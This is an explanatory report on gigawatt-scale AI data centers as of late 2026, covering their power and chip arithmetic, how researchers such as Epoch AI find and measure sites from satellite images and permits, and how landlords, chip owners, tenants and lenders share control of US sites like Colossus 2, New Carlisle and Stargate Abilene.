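# Gigawatt-Scale AI Data Centers and How Many One Country's Companies Controlled by the End of 2026

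## What is a gigawatt-scale AI data center?

A gigawatt-scale AI data center is a group of neighboring buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. Its equipment can draw about one gigawatt of electricity, roughly what a large city uses. The computers hold specialized chips, mainly graphics processing units (GPUs) from the US company Nvidia, though Google and Amazon also design their own. The first sites of this size came into operation in 2026. The largest at the end of November 2026 was Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, which belongs to SpaceXAI, formerly Elon Musk's xAI. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks such sites through satellite images and public records, estimated its computers' capacity at 1,246 megawatts.

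Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, and it is measured in watts. A megawatt (MW) is a million watts, and a gigawatt (GW) is a thousand megawatts. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a machine that draws one megawatt for one hour uses one megawatt-hour (MWh). The size of a data center is given in power, while city statistics usually give energy used over a year, so comparing them requires converting one to the other. Seattle uses around 9 million MWh a year, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. Dividing that by the 8,760 hours in a year gives an average power of about 1 GW.

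### From the substation to the chip

Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin had not reached a gigawatt by late 2026, but Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* projects 2,263 MW for its computers by 2028. Microsoft's *Inside the world's most powerful AI datacenter* (2025) describes three buildings on 315 acres, with 120 miles of underground power cable.

Electricity normally arrives through a substation beside the buildings. Some sites start on their own gas turbines, but almost all eventually connect to the grid. Nvidia's *Building the 800 VDC Ecosystem for Efficient, Scalable AI Factories* describes the usual path from there. Transformers lower the supply from around 35,000 volts to around 415. The current then passes through an uninterruptible power supply (UPS), whose batteries and electronics steady it and cover short interruptions, and through distribution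 units to the racks. Power supplies inside each rack convert it to direct current at 54 volts, and smaller converters next to the chips lower the voltage again. Each conversion loses some electricity as heat, and end-to-end efficiency can fall below 90%.

A rack is a metal cabinet a little over two meters tall. Nvidia's current design holds 72 GPUs. Each rack at Microsoft's sister site in Atlanta draws about 140 kilowatts (kW), according to Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025). Racks in data centers that do no AI work commonly draw about 10 kW. Most of the unusual engineering in AI data centers is due to this higher power density. At 54 volts, a 140 kW rack needs roughly 2,600 amperes, which takes a lot of copper. Nvidia wants the industry to move to 800 volts, which would reduce the current to 175 amperes.

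Almost all of that electricity ends up as heat, and air cannot carry it away fast enough. Pumps therefore push a liquid coolant through metal plates that sit directly on the chips. The coolant leaves the rack and passes its heat to a separate stream of water, which takes it out of the building. Two methods of getting rid of it there are common:

- A water-cooled chiller works like a refrigerator and moves the heat into an outer loop of water. A cooling tower exposes that water to the air, and evaporation cools it.
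- An air-cooled chiller also works like a refrigerator, but fans draw outside air over its coils. It uses much less water and tends to use more electricity.

The Wisconsin site recirculates its water in a closed loop past 172 twenty-foot fans along the sides of the buildings. Equipment this large has to stand outdoors, where it is visible in satellite images, and outsiders use it to estimate how much power a site can draw.

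Most sites also have diesel generators, which take over from the batteries in a longer outage. Plans for one site Amazon is building for the AI company Anthropic include 238 of them, according to Epoch AI. In Atlanta, however, Microsoft judged the local grid reliable enough to leave out both the UPS and on-site generation for its GPUs.

The remaining parts are the network and the storage. Within a rack, Nvidia's NVLink connections join all 72 GPUs so tightly that software can treat them as one very large processor. Switches and cables join the racks into groups and the groups into a cluster. Separate buildings hold the training data and the ordinary processors that prepare it. In Wisconsin, the storage systems are five football fields long.

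### Measures of size

In this report, a *site* is one or more nearby buildings (within about 10 km, as a rule of thumb) that run AI chips and share a chip owner or operator. Epoch AI uses this definition for its database. It does not require the buildings to be networked together, so a site may not work as a single machine.

*IT power* is the electrical capacity of the computing equipment alone. *Facility power* adds cooling, conversion losses, lighting and other overheads. The ratio of the two capacities is the *peak power usage effectiveness*, or peak PUE:

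facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Epoch AI's *Methodology* assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers (companies such as Google and Amazon that run very large data centers) and 1.4 for everyone else, unless there is better evidence for a particular site. The more familiar PUE that companies publish is based on average energy use over a period, and it is lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. The 99 sites in Epoch AI's database in early December 2026 had a combined IT power of 15.7 GW and facility power of 20.4 GW, a ratio of 1.3.

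Whether a site counts as gigawatt-scale can depend on whether IT power or facility power is measured. With a peak PUE of 1.3, a site with 800 MW of IT power has 1,040 MW of facility power, so it exceeds a gigawatt only by facility power. Press releases often omit which measure was used.

Both measure *capacity*, the power a site can draw. Average consumption is lower, typically 60 to 80% of capacity according to Epoch AI, because chips sit idle some of the time and equipment needs maintenance. At 70%, a site with 1 GW of facility power would use about 6.1 million MWh a year. The world's data centers used 485 million MWh in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, so the site's annual use would equal a little over 1% of that total.

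Power is a poor measure of how much computing a site can do, because newer chips do more with each watt. The usual unit for computing capacity is the *H100-equivalent* (H100e), the number of Nvidia's 2022 H100 chips that would match the site's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic. One H100 can perform 1,979 trillion such operations a second. The unit doesn't account for memory or networking, which also affect how fast real jobs run, so it is only a rough guide when comparing very different chips.

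### How many chips a gigawatt runs

A hypothetical site has 1 GW of facility power, a peak PUE of 1.3, and only Nvidia B300s, the GPUs used in the company's GB300 NVL72 rack.

The B300 itself draws up to 1.4 kW, and its share of the server's ordinary processors, memory and network cards draws more. SpaceX, which owns Colossus 2, listed one batch of 110,000 of these chips at the site with 220 MW of "compute power" in its stock-market filing, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*. Epoch AI takes this to mean the power of the servers, which works out to 2.0 kW per chip. It adds 14% for the rest of the IT equipment, such as switches and storage, for a total of 2.28 kW per chip.

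The speed of the chip comes from its data sheet. Nvidia lists 720 quadrillion 8-bit operations a second for a rack of 72, or 10 quadrillion per chip. That number assumes "sparsity", a shortcut that skips zeros and doubles the headline speed. Training runs generally do not use it, so the figure to work with is half as large. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72* gives the same 5 quadrillion, or 5,000 trillion. The calculation is then:

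1. 1,000 MW ÷ 1.3 = 769 MW of IT power
2. 769,000 kW ÷ 2.28 kW = about 337,000 chips
3. 5,000 ÷ 1,979 = about 2.53 H100e per chip
4. 337,000 × 2.53 = about 850,000 H100e

Colossus 2 provides a check on this estimate. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* lists it at 1,475,000 H100e on 1,246 MW of IT power, after a revision on November 27, 2026. At that ratio, 769 MW would support about 910,000 H100e. The small gap is probably due to a later, larger batch of chips, for which the filing implies only about 1.8 kW of server power per chip. A fair working figure for this generation seems to be 850,000 to 900,000 H100e per gigawatt of facility power, or 1.1 to 1.2 million per gigawatt of IT power.

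By the same arithmetic, each B300 accounts for almost 3 kW of the facility's power, of which the chip itself uses 1.4 kW. *What you need to know about AI energy use* (Ostrovsky, 2026) likewise reports that less than half of the power in an AI data center goes to the chips.

The computing capacity of a gigawatt data center depends heavily on its chips. Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, which uses the company's own Trainium chips, had 1,037 MW of IT power and 818,000 H100e at the end of November 2026. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, had a fifth less power but a quarter more computing capacity. Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, will widen the range. Nvidia specifies 40,000 Rubin chips for a 100 MW facility, and their combined speed works out to about 350,000 H100e. Ten such facilities would have about 3.5 million H100e, three to four times as much as a gigawatt of B300s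 provides.

### Why the chips are in one place

Training a large model repeats a short cycle a huge number of times. The model predicts the next piece of a text, and software compares the prediction with the real continuation and slightly adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. Thousands of GPUs share this work. Each computes briefly, then all of them exchange results before the next round can begin, and any GPU waiting for data sits idle.

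Fast links therefore matter a lot, and they work best over short distances. According to SemiAnalysis, each chip in a GB300 rack can send 900 gigabytes a second to the others in the rack. Its connection to the rest of the building carries 800 gigabits (100 gigabytes) a second, a ninth as much. The faster links run over copper cable, which has a limited reach, so a more powerful system has to fit more chips into the same space. Microsoft put its racks on two floors because a rack directly overhead needs less cable than one at the far end of a hall.

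Because the chips work in unison, they all pause at once to exchange data, and the whole site's power draw drops, then jumps back a moment later. Nvidia says a rack can go from about 30% of its maximum power to 100% within milliseconds. Across a large site, the swings can reach hundreds of megawatts, enough to disturb the public grid. Operators absorb the swings with capacitors near the racks and large batteries near the grid connection. Microsoft also gives idle chips extra work to keep the load steady.

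The need for fast links explains dense buildings better than it explains gigawatt sites. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, on the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s, using around 5 × 10²⁶ operations. The example site above could do that in three and a half days at its theoretical peak, and in a few weeks at realistic speeds. Companies build gigawatt sites partly because training runs are growing quickly. According to Epoch AI, a single site also needs regulatory approval only once and has fewer network connections that can fail during a run. However, spreading out lets a company use spare electricity wherever it finds it, and Microsoft already links its sites with dedicated fiber so that it can train across several of them.

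Much of the work at these sites is testing ideas and serving users rather than big training runs. Developers test ideas on smaller models, most of which never reach the public. Ostrovsky reports that at OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final training run took less than a quarter of the spending on computing for research and development. The industry calls serving users inference. A 100-word prompt to a free chatbot uses about 0.6 watt-hours, including a share of the energy that went into developing the model, so a gigawatt could supply about 1.7 billion such prompts in an hour. Agents that write software for hours use far more energy than a single prompt.

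Companies can build AI data centers far from users, where they find power and land, because the distance adds little delay. A signal takes about 12.5 milliseconds to travel from Texas to New York, while a model may take ten seconds to write a long answer.

### Growth since 2024

Epoch AI's record of the largest site at each date begins with Colossus 1, also in Memphis. The last row comes from Epoch AI's later work on Colossus 2.

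| Date | Largest site | Computing capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,110,000 |

By this record, the maximum doubled about every seven months, or grew 3.3-fold a year. The fit rests on only ten estimates, and the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year when Epoch AI varied the data within plausible errors. The record for IT power has grown more slowly, doubling every ten months since mid-2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Better chips account for the difference. If both rates are right, each watt at the largest site provided about 1.4 times as much computing as a year earlier.

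### Who does what at a site

Up to four kinds of company have a stake in one site, so any count of sites by company depends on which kind is counted. The *landlord* owns the land and buildings and usually arranges their construction. The *chip owner* buys the AI chips, which together with their servers and network make up about two thirds of the total cost. The *tenant* rents the computing capacity and runs its models there. The *financier* lends or invests the money. This role has grown because, according to the IEA, data center investment is now too large for technology companies to finance from their own balance sheets.

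In Abilene, the developer Crusoe built the campus, Oracle owns the chips, and OpenAI uses them. Meta owns the chips at its Prometheus site in Ohio and runs its own models on them. SpaceX owns and uses the chips at Colossus 2, and also rents capacity there to Anthropic, a competitor.

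## How can outsiders find these sites and measure them?

No official register of data centers exists because the law does not require companies to register them, according to *About our Data*, the notes to Data Center Map, an online directory dating back to 2007. Every list is therefore an unofficial compilation. The most detailed public list of AI sites is probably Epoch AI's. Its researchers start from a lead, locate the site in satellite images, and collect permits and company statements. They then estimate the site's power, usually from the cooling equipment outside the buildings.

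### Finding a site

Most leads come from company announcements, news reports, social media posts and other people's databases. The New York Times first alerted Epoch AI to Amazon's data centers in Mississippi, and the researchers knew only that some of them were in Madison County. They searched images of the county for freshly cleared land, zoomed in on the large buildings there, and recognized the design from an Amazon site in Indiana. Searching for one site often turns up others. While looking for part of Meta's Prometheus in an Ohio business park, the researchers came across Amazon and Microsoft data centers.

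Searching local records is hard because many filings don't use the words "data center". Tom's Guide's *How to tell if Big Tech is secretly building…* lists "technology campus", "advanced manufacturing" and "flex space" among the labels that can refer to one. A huge plot of land near high-voltage lines, with plans for a new substation, is a better clue than the project's name.

Epoch AI mostly lists sites that began operating in 2024 or later and should reach roughly 100 MW of IT power when finished, with a lower threshold outside the United States. It adds a planned site only once construction has started and completion looks likely.

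### What satellite images show

Three features in combination distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or a factory:

- **Cooling equipment:** rectangular units with fans on top, standing around the buildings or on the roof.
- **Backup generators:** smaller rectangular units in a row along the building, without fans and sometimes with visible exhaust stacks.
- **A substation:** in the United States, usually a gray slab with boxes and cables on top. In China a building often covers it, but the cables coming out remain visible.

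Trucks and loading areas around the edges suggest a warehouse rather than a data center, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, a study by a trained imagery analyst.

Free images from the European Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters, which is enough to follow land clearing and the completion of roofs. Counting the fans on a cooling unit requires a resolution of about 30 centimeters. Commercial images cost roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, depending on the area, resolution and provider.

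Outsiders can also use a series of images to check a company's announcements. Khazna, a data center company in the United Arab Emirates, reported on April 21, 2025 that the "steel structures" of its site in Ajman were complete. An image from April 3 showed unfinished foundations, and the Federation of American Scientists found that the steel was only nearing completion around August. Khazna may have meant something narrower by the phrase. The company had first promised an operational site by the third quarter of 2025, but later gave December 2026 as the date for the initial phase.

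It is much harder to tell from above when a finished building starts operating, and doing so takes judgment. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* reports that Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, but had fewer cars beside them than Buildings 1 and 2. On April 22, Oracle posted that 200 MW was operational, which matched only the first two buildings. Epoch AI therefore dated the start of operations at Buildings 3 and 4 to late May.

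There was no such statement for Buildings 7 and 8, the last two on the campus. In March, Building 8 looked about as far along as Building 3 had the previous September. The researchers allowed it the same seven months and counted Buildings 7 and 8 as operational from November 1. A quarter of the site's 824 MW of IT power therefore depends on this comparison with Building 3. The comparison is also a little loose, because Building 3 would have had to start in April to take seven months, and the timeline on the same page has it starting in late May.

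### What permits and companies disclose

Permits fill in much of what images leave out, and different documents help with different things:

- **Air quality permits** are the most useful. Diesel generators and gas turbines pollute, so their owners normally need one, and it lists the number of machines and the capacity of each. Applications often include blueprints, the address, the owner and the number of buildings planned.
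- **Building and construction filings** help with dates. One Texas filing gave December 24, 2025 as the expected completion date for four data halls in Abilene's Building 2.
- **Documents on the cooling system** can state how much water flows through it, which gives its capacity directly.
- **Tax agreements** with local governments sometimes add details about a project.

Backup capacity used to be a good guide to a site's peak power, but it has become less reliable because the largest sites increasingly install backup for only part of their load.

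A permit also describes what a company may install, which can differ a lot from what is there. In March 2026, Mississippi regulators permitted 41 permanent generators totaling about 1.2 GW for Colossus 2. The data company Cleanview reports that in mid-May, satellite images showed an estimated 59 turbines with about 1.3 GW of capacity, and none of them were the permanent units. The Federation of American Scientists reports that a 2025 flight over Colossus 1 found 35 turbines, where xAI had been offered permits for 15.

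Company statements vary more in quality. Oracle told investors on September 10, 2026 that it had delivered six of Abilene's eight buildings, totaling 618 MW. That is six times the 103 MW of IT power per building that the developer, Crusoe, had reported earlier, so Oracle was counting IT power. Claims made for publicity deserve more suspicion. In January 2026, after Elon Musk had presented Colossus 2 as a gigawatt site, Epoch AI's images showed only 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*.

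Outsiders can also use suppliers' disclosures. SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2 First Gigawatt Datacenter* found that Solaris, a listed company that rents out gas turbines, was using about 400 MW of its 600 MW fleet to serve xAI in 2025.

### From fans to megawatts

The main estimate starts with the cooling equipment. Epoch AI collected specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a statistical model to them. From the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up, the model predicts how much heat the unit can remove. The IT power follows from that:

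IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat that the cooling equipment also removes from power supplies and lighting, so total cooling capacity lies between IT power and facility power. Multiplying IT power by the peak PUE gives facility power.

Where the number of chips is known, a different formula is more reliable:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × 1.14

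The factor of 1.14, which allows for switches and storage, comes from expert advice and the reference design for one of Nvidia's racks. SpaceX's stock-market filing lists about 110,000 chips and 210 MW for the first cluster at Colossus 2. Epoch AI takes the 210 MW to be server power, and multiplying it by 1.14 gives 239 MW of IT power. Epoch AI had counted 121 chillers in an image from September 2025, enough for about 200 MW, so the two methods roughly agree.

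Estimating a site's computing capacity also requires knowing its chip type, which is usually not public. The researchers infer it from what the owner was buying at the time, assuming that chips go into service one quarter after their sale. For a Google site that opened in early 2026, for example, they assume a mix of the company's two latest chip generations. Because the chip type is inferred, H100e figures are less certain than power figures at most sites.

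#### Google Omaha

Beside one building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, the researchers counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model put their total capacity at 210.5 MW, or about 30 MW per tower. A permit document gave the flow of water as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, three gallons per minute correspond to one "cooling tower ton", which is 4,396 watts of heat:

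144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 watts = 211.7 MW

The two results differ by less than 1%. Both are for cooling capacity, and the IT power must be lower. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the default for Google, the cooling overhead would be between 1 and 1.2, so these towers could support roughly 175 to 210 MW of IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW for the whole site. The permit is good evidence that the model estimates the capacity of such towers correctly, but it doesn't show how much of that capacity Google uses.

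#### Stargate Abilene

For one building in Abilene, Epoch AI had six values for facility power, some from direct reports of power capacity and others from its own estimates based on cooling equipment and chips. They ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and the researchers chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent. That figure also fits Crusoe's 103 MW of IT power, because it is 1.43 times as large, close to the default peak PUE of 1.4 for companies that are not hyperscalers.

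The six sources would give a total of between 1,112 and 1,520 MW for the eight buildings. The disagreement matters less because all six put the finished campus above a gigawatt of facility power, though its IT power would be below a gigawatt.

### How large the errors are

Epoch AI's cooling model gave almost perfect estimates in the two cases where Epoch AI obtained the true cooling capacity. Where it had some other reference value, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. These comparisons probably overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers had used the reference data to tune it. Product specifications suggest that a cooling unit's real capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the prediction, depending on how the operator runs it.

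Epoch AI expects its IT power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80% of the time. If the estimate is 1,000 MW, the true value is probably between 714 and 1,400 MW. Cooling equipment alone therefore can't show that a site estimated at just over a gigawatt has actually reached one. A chip count or a company filing helps a lot in such cases.

Agreement between methods is reassuring but not conclusive. In June 2026, estimates of IT power at Colossus 2 were at least 946 MW from the filing, about 850 MW from the cooling equipment and about 900 MW from the turbines. Epoch AI still raised its estimate for the site by almost a third in November. The filing had given only a minimum for the latest expansion.

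The worst known error came from misidentified equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook a field of large fans for evaporative cooling towers, and their model estimated 1.5 GW. They realized this was unrealistic for a building of that size, and later learned that the fans belonged to air-cooled condensers, which remove much less heat for their size. The estimates stayed too high for some time. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Microsoft's Fairwater data center will use more power than Los Angeles* still projected around a gigawatt for each of four buildings, though it described these figures as more speculative than usual. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* put Building 1 at 369 MW of IT power and projected about the same for Building 2.

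The plan for the rest of the site had also changed. An image from May 2026 showed that workers had replaced the earthworks for the original design with earthworks for nine new buildings. Permits alone would not have revealed this change, although they are among the best evidence of what a company intends to build.

### What the database misses

Epoch AI estimated on December 3, 2026 that its database covered 46% of the world's operating AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The interval is wide partly because the total is based on estimates of how many chips manufacturers have sold. The database began in November 2025 with 13 US sites and about 15% of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025). By September 2026, it covered 86 sites and 44% of the total.

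Much of the missing half is probably in older data centers and in those below 100 MW, which are harder to find and can add up to a lot of computing. The researchers look for the biggest sites first, so the gap doesn't imply that many gigawatt sites are missing. Still, nobody can show from these figures that the list of large sites is complete.

Some sites are also visible but hard to measure. Amazon's standard building can house tens of thousands of the company's Trainium chips, but it has no obvious fans outside, and the cooling model does not cover it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as racks draw more power. For now, estimates of such sites must rely on other evidence, such as permits and chip counts.

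The main problem outside the United States is getting documents, because many governments don't put permits online. US local authorities also vary in whether they do. Satellites can still photograph the buildings, but without documents it is hard to tell what a company plans to add, especially before construction starts.

The tenant is the hardest fact to establish at any site, because nothing on the outside of a building shows who rents the chips and AI companies often keep these arrangements secret. In *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, Epoch AI said it did not know whether Microsoft would be the tenant of two new buildings then under construction at Microsoft's Atlanta campus. A count of sites by tenant is therefore less reliable than a count by chip owner, even if every power estimate is correct.

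### Other trackers

Several other organizations follow large data centers, but they count different things. The Uptime Institute, which certifies data centers, tracks announced projects in *Giant data center power plans reach extreme levels* (2026). SemiAnalysis sells access to its database, which the industry newsletter Data Center Richness describes in *Data Centers 2026* (2026).

| Tracker | What it counts | Who can check it |
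|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 99 AI sites, by operational and projected power | Anyone: the data are free to download, with a published method and change log |
| SemiAnalysis | About 5,000 data centers worldwide, including multi-campus clusters | Mainly paying clients |
| Uptime Institute | 377 projects above 100 MW announced since 2021, by planned power | Readers of its January 2026 report see totals and seven named campuses |

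SemiAnalysis draws on property records, permits, power usage, freedom of information requests and satellite images, which it processes with computer vision. Its coverage is broader than Epoch AI's. Its information may also be better, but outsiders can't easily tell.

SemiAnalysis and Epoch AI also rank sites differently because they disagree about what counts as one site. SemiAnalysis includes ordinary cloud computing and adds up campuses that high-speed links connect, while Epoch AI counts neighboring buildings that run AI chips. In a ranking from around the start of 2026, SemiAnalysis put two groups of Google campuses first, around Omaha and around Columbus, Ohio. It estimated that the Columbus group had more than a gigawatt of computing capacity, of which about 500 MW served AI. It ranked Amazon's New Carlisle fourth, although that site would be the first to reach a gigawatt by Epoch AI's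 definition.

Uptime's totals are much larger because they count planned projects. Those announced in 2025 alone add up to 181 GW. Uptime expects only half of all proposals to go ahead, and only half of those to reach their full power. Its data are a useful guide to companies' ambitions but of little use for counting the gigawatt sites that exist.

Government figures mostly cover total energy use or broad classes of buildings. The IEA's estimate of the world's data center consumption, for instance, cannot be broken down by site. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) has counted individual sites in a related industry, identifying 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026). The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, publishes an atlas of data center locations, but compiles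 it from permits, news and other open sources, much as private trackers do. Such statistics can provide a check on totals, but outsiders still need images and documents about a particular site to tell whether it has passed a gigawatt.

### Could a large site be hidden?

Hiding a gigawatt site completely would be very difficult. Removing a gigawatt of heat would take more than 30 cooling towers with the capacity of those in Omaha, or around 600 chillers like the first ones at Colossus 2. The owner would also have to conceal a year or more of construction and either a very large grid connection or a power plant.

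Sites much smaller than a gigawatt are already detectable when nobody tries to hide them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Joshua Clymer's test of a satellite image classifier, which recognized every data center in the sample above 10 MW, one hundredth of a gigawatt, and missed all four below that size. But the sample was small, and recognizing a data center in a given image is easier than searching a whole country for one.

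The Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic about such a search. It says even very large data centers may look too generic for analysts to find without knowing roughly where they are. The study's author had tried the method while working on Epoch AI's database. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) similarly warns that AI data centers are unlikely to look different from others in satellite images and may be mistaken for industrial buildings. Infrared images could help, since a working data center stays at a fairly constant temperature all day. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can take such images at a resolution of 3.5 meters.

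An owner could therefore more plausibly disguise a site than hide it, perhaps by presenting it as a factory or a cryptocurrency mine, which also draws steady power around the clock. Larger sites are harder to disguise. The largest mines in the EIA's count had about 500 MW, so a gigawatt site would stand out even among them.

Chip records provide another, weaker check. Researchers had traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remainder is traceable. That would leave about a million chips unaccounted for, enough for at least one gigawatt site. The records alone therefore can't rule out a hidden site, and the case against one depends mainly on the physical evidence.

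A government that controlled the permits, the power company and the press could hide more than a private company could. Koopmanschap and Barten think that deliberately hiding 100,000 H100e would be difficult but not impossible, and a gigawatt site with current Nvidia chips has eight or nine times that much. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) consider underwater sites a less likely way to hide computing than underground or disguised sites on land. An owner with a lot of computing to hide would probably do better to spread it over many small buildings. A hundred 10 MW sites would have the same total power as one gigawatt site but would not appear in a count of gigawatt sites.

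## What does it mean for a country's companies to control a site?

The landlord, chip owner, tenant, operators, lenders and at least one government usually share control of a gigawatt site. Many of them could shut the site down, but very few could put it to use. Any count of the sites that US or Chinese companies control therefore depends on which party is treated as the controller. A workable rule is to assign each site to the chip owner's home country and report the tenant alongside. Almost any rule gives the same answer for the large US sites, but the answer for Stargate UAE, a new site in Abu Dhabi, depends on the rule.

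### What each party can do

Landlords can sell the land and buildings, normally with the existing lease attached, and can lease out any space that nobody has taken. In Abilene, OpenAI and Oracle dropped a planned expansion, and the developer Crusoe leased it to Microsoft instead, according to Lockwood's *AI datacenters*. Landlords can usually inspect the premises after giving notice, but they have no right to use the chips or see what the chips are computing. They also can't evict a tenant who keeps to the lease.

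The chip owner can sell the chips, borrow against them, move them to another building, or rent them to someone else once the current contract allows it. Cutting off a paying tenant earlier would be technically easy but would normally breach the contract. The chip owner also doesn't own what a tenant makes with the chips. When SpaceX agreed to rent computing capacity to Google in June 2026, Google kept ownership of its models and data under the terms, according to extracts from SpaceX's stock-market filing in an investment newsletter, robonomics' *SpaceX*.

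In day-to-day operation, one team runs the power and cooling, and another manages the computers and assigns them to customers. The two teams may work for different companies. Either team could quickly shut down the site. The second team can also see how busy the machines are, and may be able to access the data on them unless the tenant has taken precautions. Neither team has the right to sell the equipment or choose a new tenant.

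The tenant decides what the chips compute. It can train a model, serve customers or leave the machines idle, and some contracts let it pass capacity on to others. It can't sell the chips, and its access ends with the contract. A tenant with a fixed ten-year term has much more secure control than one whose supplier can end the contract on three months' notice, so the notice period is probably the most important thing to know about a lease, though companies rarely publish it.

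A lender has little say while the borrower keeps paying, although loan agreements often require regular reports and restrict sales of the equipment. After a default, a lender with a claim on the equipment may take possession of it under the Uniform Commercial Code, which US states have adopted. The lender may also disable the equipment and sell it on site. A bankruptcy filing by the borrower normally freezes these rights until a court decides otherwise. Even a lender who is free to act may prefer to leave the chips running, because the tenant's rent repays the loan.

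The government of the territory where a data center is located can refuse permits, send inspectors, order a shutdown or take the property. In the United States, the Constitution requires the government to pay compensation for property it takes, and the Defense Production Act lets the president require a company to fill defense orders before other orders. A foreign government has to rely on export licenses for the chips and orders to its own companies. Either government would still need electricity, spare parts and people who know how to run the machines if it took legal control of the data center.

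### Three sites in the United States

#### New Carlisle

New Carlisle is the simplest case of control. Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, built the 1,200-acre campus on Indiana farmland, as DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) describes. Amazon both designed and bought the chips. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists Anthropic as the only user.

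Amazon therefore has nearly every power over the site except the right to use the capacity that Anthropic rents. The contract is not public, so outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic may stay or whether Amazon could give some of the buildings to another customer. Both companies are probably reluctant to end the arrangement because the site uses Amazon's Trainium chips. A new tenant would have to adapt software written for Nvidia's GPUs to run on them.

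#### Colossus 2

More is known about the contracts at Colossus 2 because SpaceX had to describe them when it sold shares to the public. SpaceX acquired xAI, the original developer, on February 2, 2026. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Elon Musk's Class B shares have ten votes each, and their holders elect a majority of the board. Musk can therefore decide what the chip owner does.

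Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 for the use of about 325,000 Nvidia GPUs across Colossus 1 and Colossus 2. robonomics estimates that about 95,000 of these are at Colossus 2, assuming Anthropic rents all of Colossus 1. That would be about a sixth of the roughly 585,000 chips that Epoch AI's November figures imply for the site. SpaceX uses much of the rest itself. When it first filed, it was training its Grok 5 model there, according to an extract that the software developer Simon Willison (2026) published.

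Although the term is three years, the original filing allowed either company to end the agreements on 90 days' notice. The revised version added an initial period of three months before either could give notice. capefearadvisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* reports that Musk described the deal on X as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice after that, and warned that SpaceX might reclaim the capacity if computing became very scarce. The initial period had ended by December 2026. Unless the companies have since changed the terms, SpaceX could have given notice at the start of that month and had the capacity back in early March 2027, and Anthropic could have left just as quickly.

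Google's agreement has a similar clause, under which either side can give 90 days' notice after the end of 2026. The agreement covers about 110,000 GPUs for $920 million a month from October 2026. The published extract does not name the site, although robonomics assumes it is Colossus 2. Google may therefore be a tenant there too, but the August version of Epoch AI's tenant list included only Anthropic, Cursor and SpaceXAI.

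Cursor, a coding tool, has changed category since it became a tenant. SpaceX agreed in the second quarter of 2026 to buy its maker, Anysphere, for $60 billion, according to SiliconANGLE. By October, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) listed the acquisition as one reason for SpaceX's higher AI revenue. A merger can thus change a site's list of tenants even if the chips stay where they are.

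#### Stargate Abilene

Abilene has the longest chain of companies. Lancium owns the land and electrical infrastructure, according to an unsigned directory, Data Center Observer's *Organizations*. Crusoe developed the buildings. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* also lists the investment firms Blue Owl and Primary Digital Infrastructure as parties to the project. Epoch AI believes Oracle owns the chips but doesn't operate the facility. It therefore took Oracle's statement that it had "delivered" buildings to its customer, OpenAI, to mean that the chips were installed and ready.

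Each company depends on the next. If OpenAI left, Oracle would still own the chips and could look for another customer, but it would need the landlord's buildings and power to run them. If Oracle failed, OpenAI couldn't simply keep using the site by paying Crusoe, because the chips might go to Oracle's creditors or to a buyer. The contracts may well cover these events, but they are not public.

The expansion that Microsoft took over could also count as part of the same site or as a separate one. If Microsoft fills the new buildings with its own chips and Crusoe operates the whole campus, the campus would be one site when grouped by operator and two when grouped by chip owner. The definition in Epoch AI's *Data Centers* allows either. Epoch AI evidently treats the expansion as separate, since its projection for Stargate Abilene includes only Oracle's eight buildings. Both chip owners would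 be American, so the choice affects the number of sites and the company totals but not the sites' nationality.

### Stargate UAE

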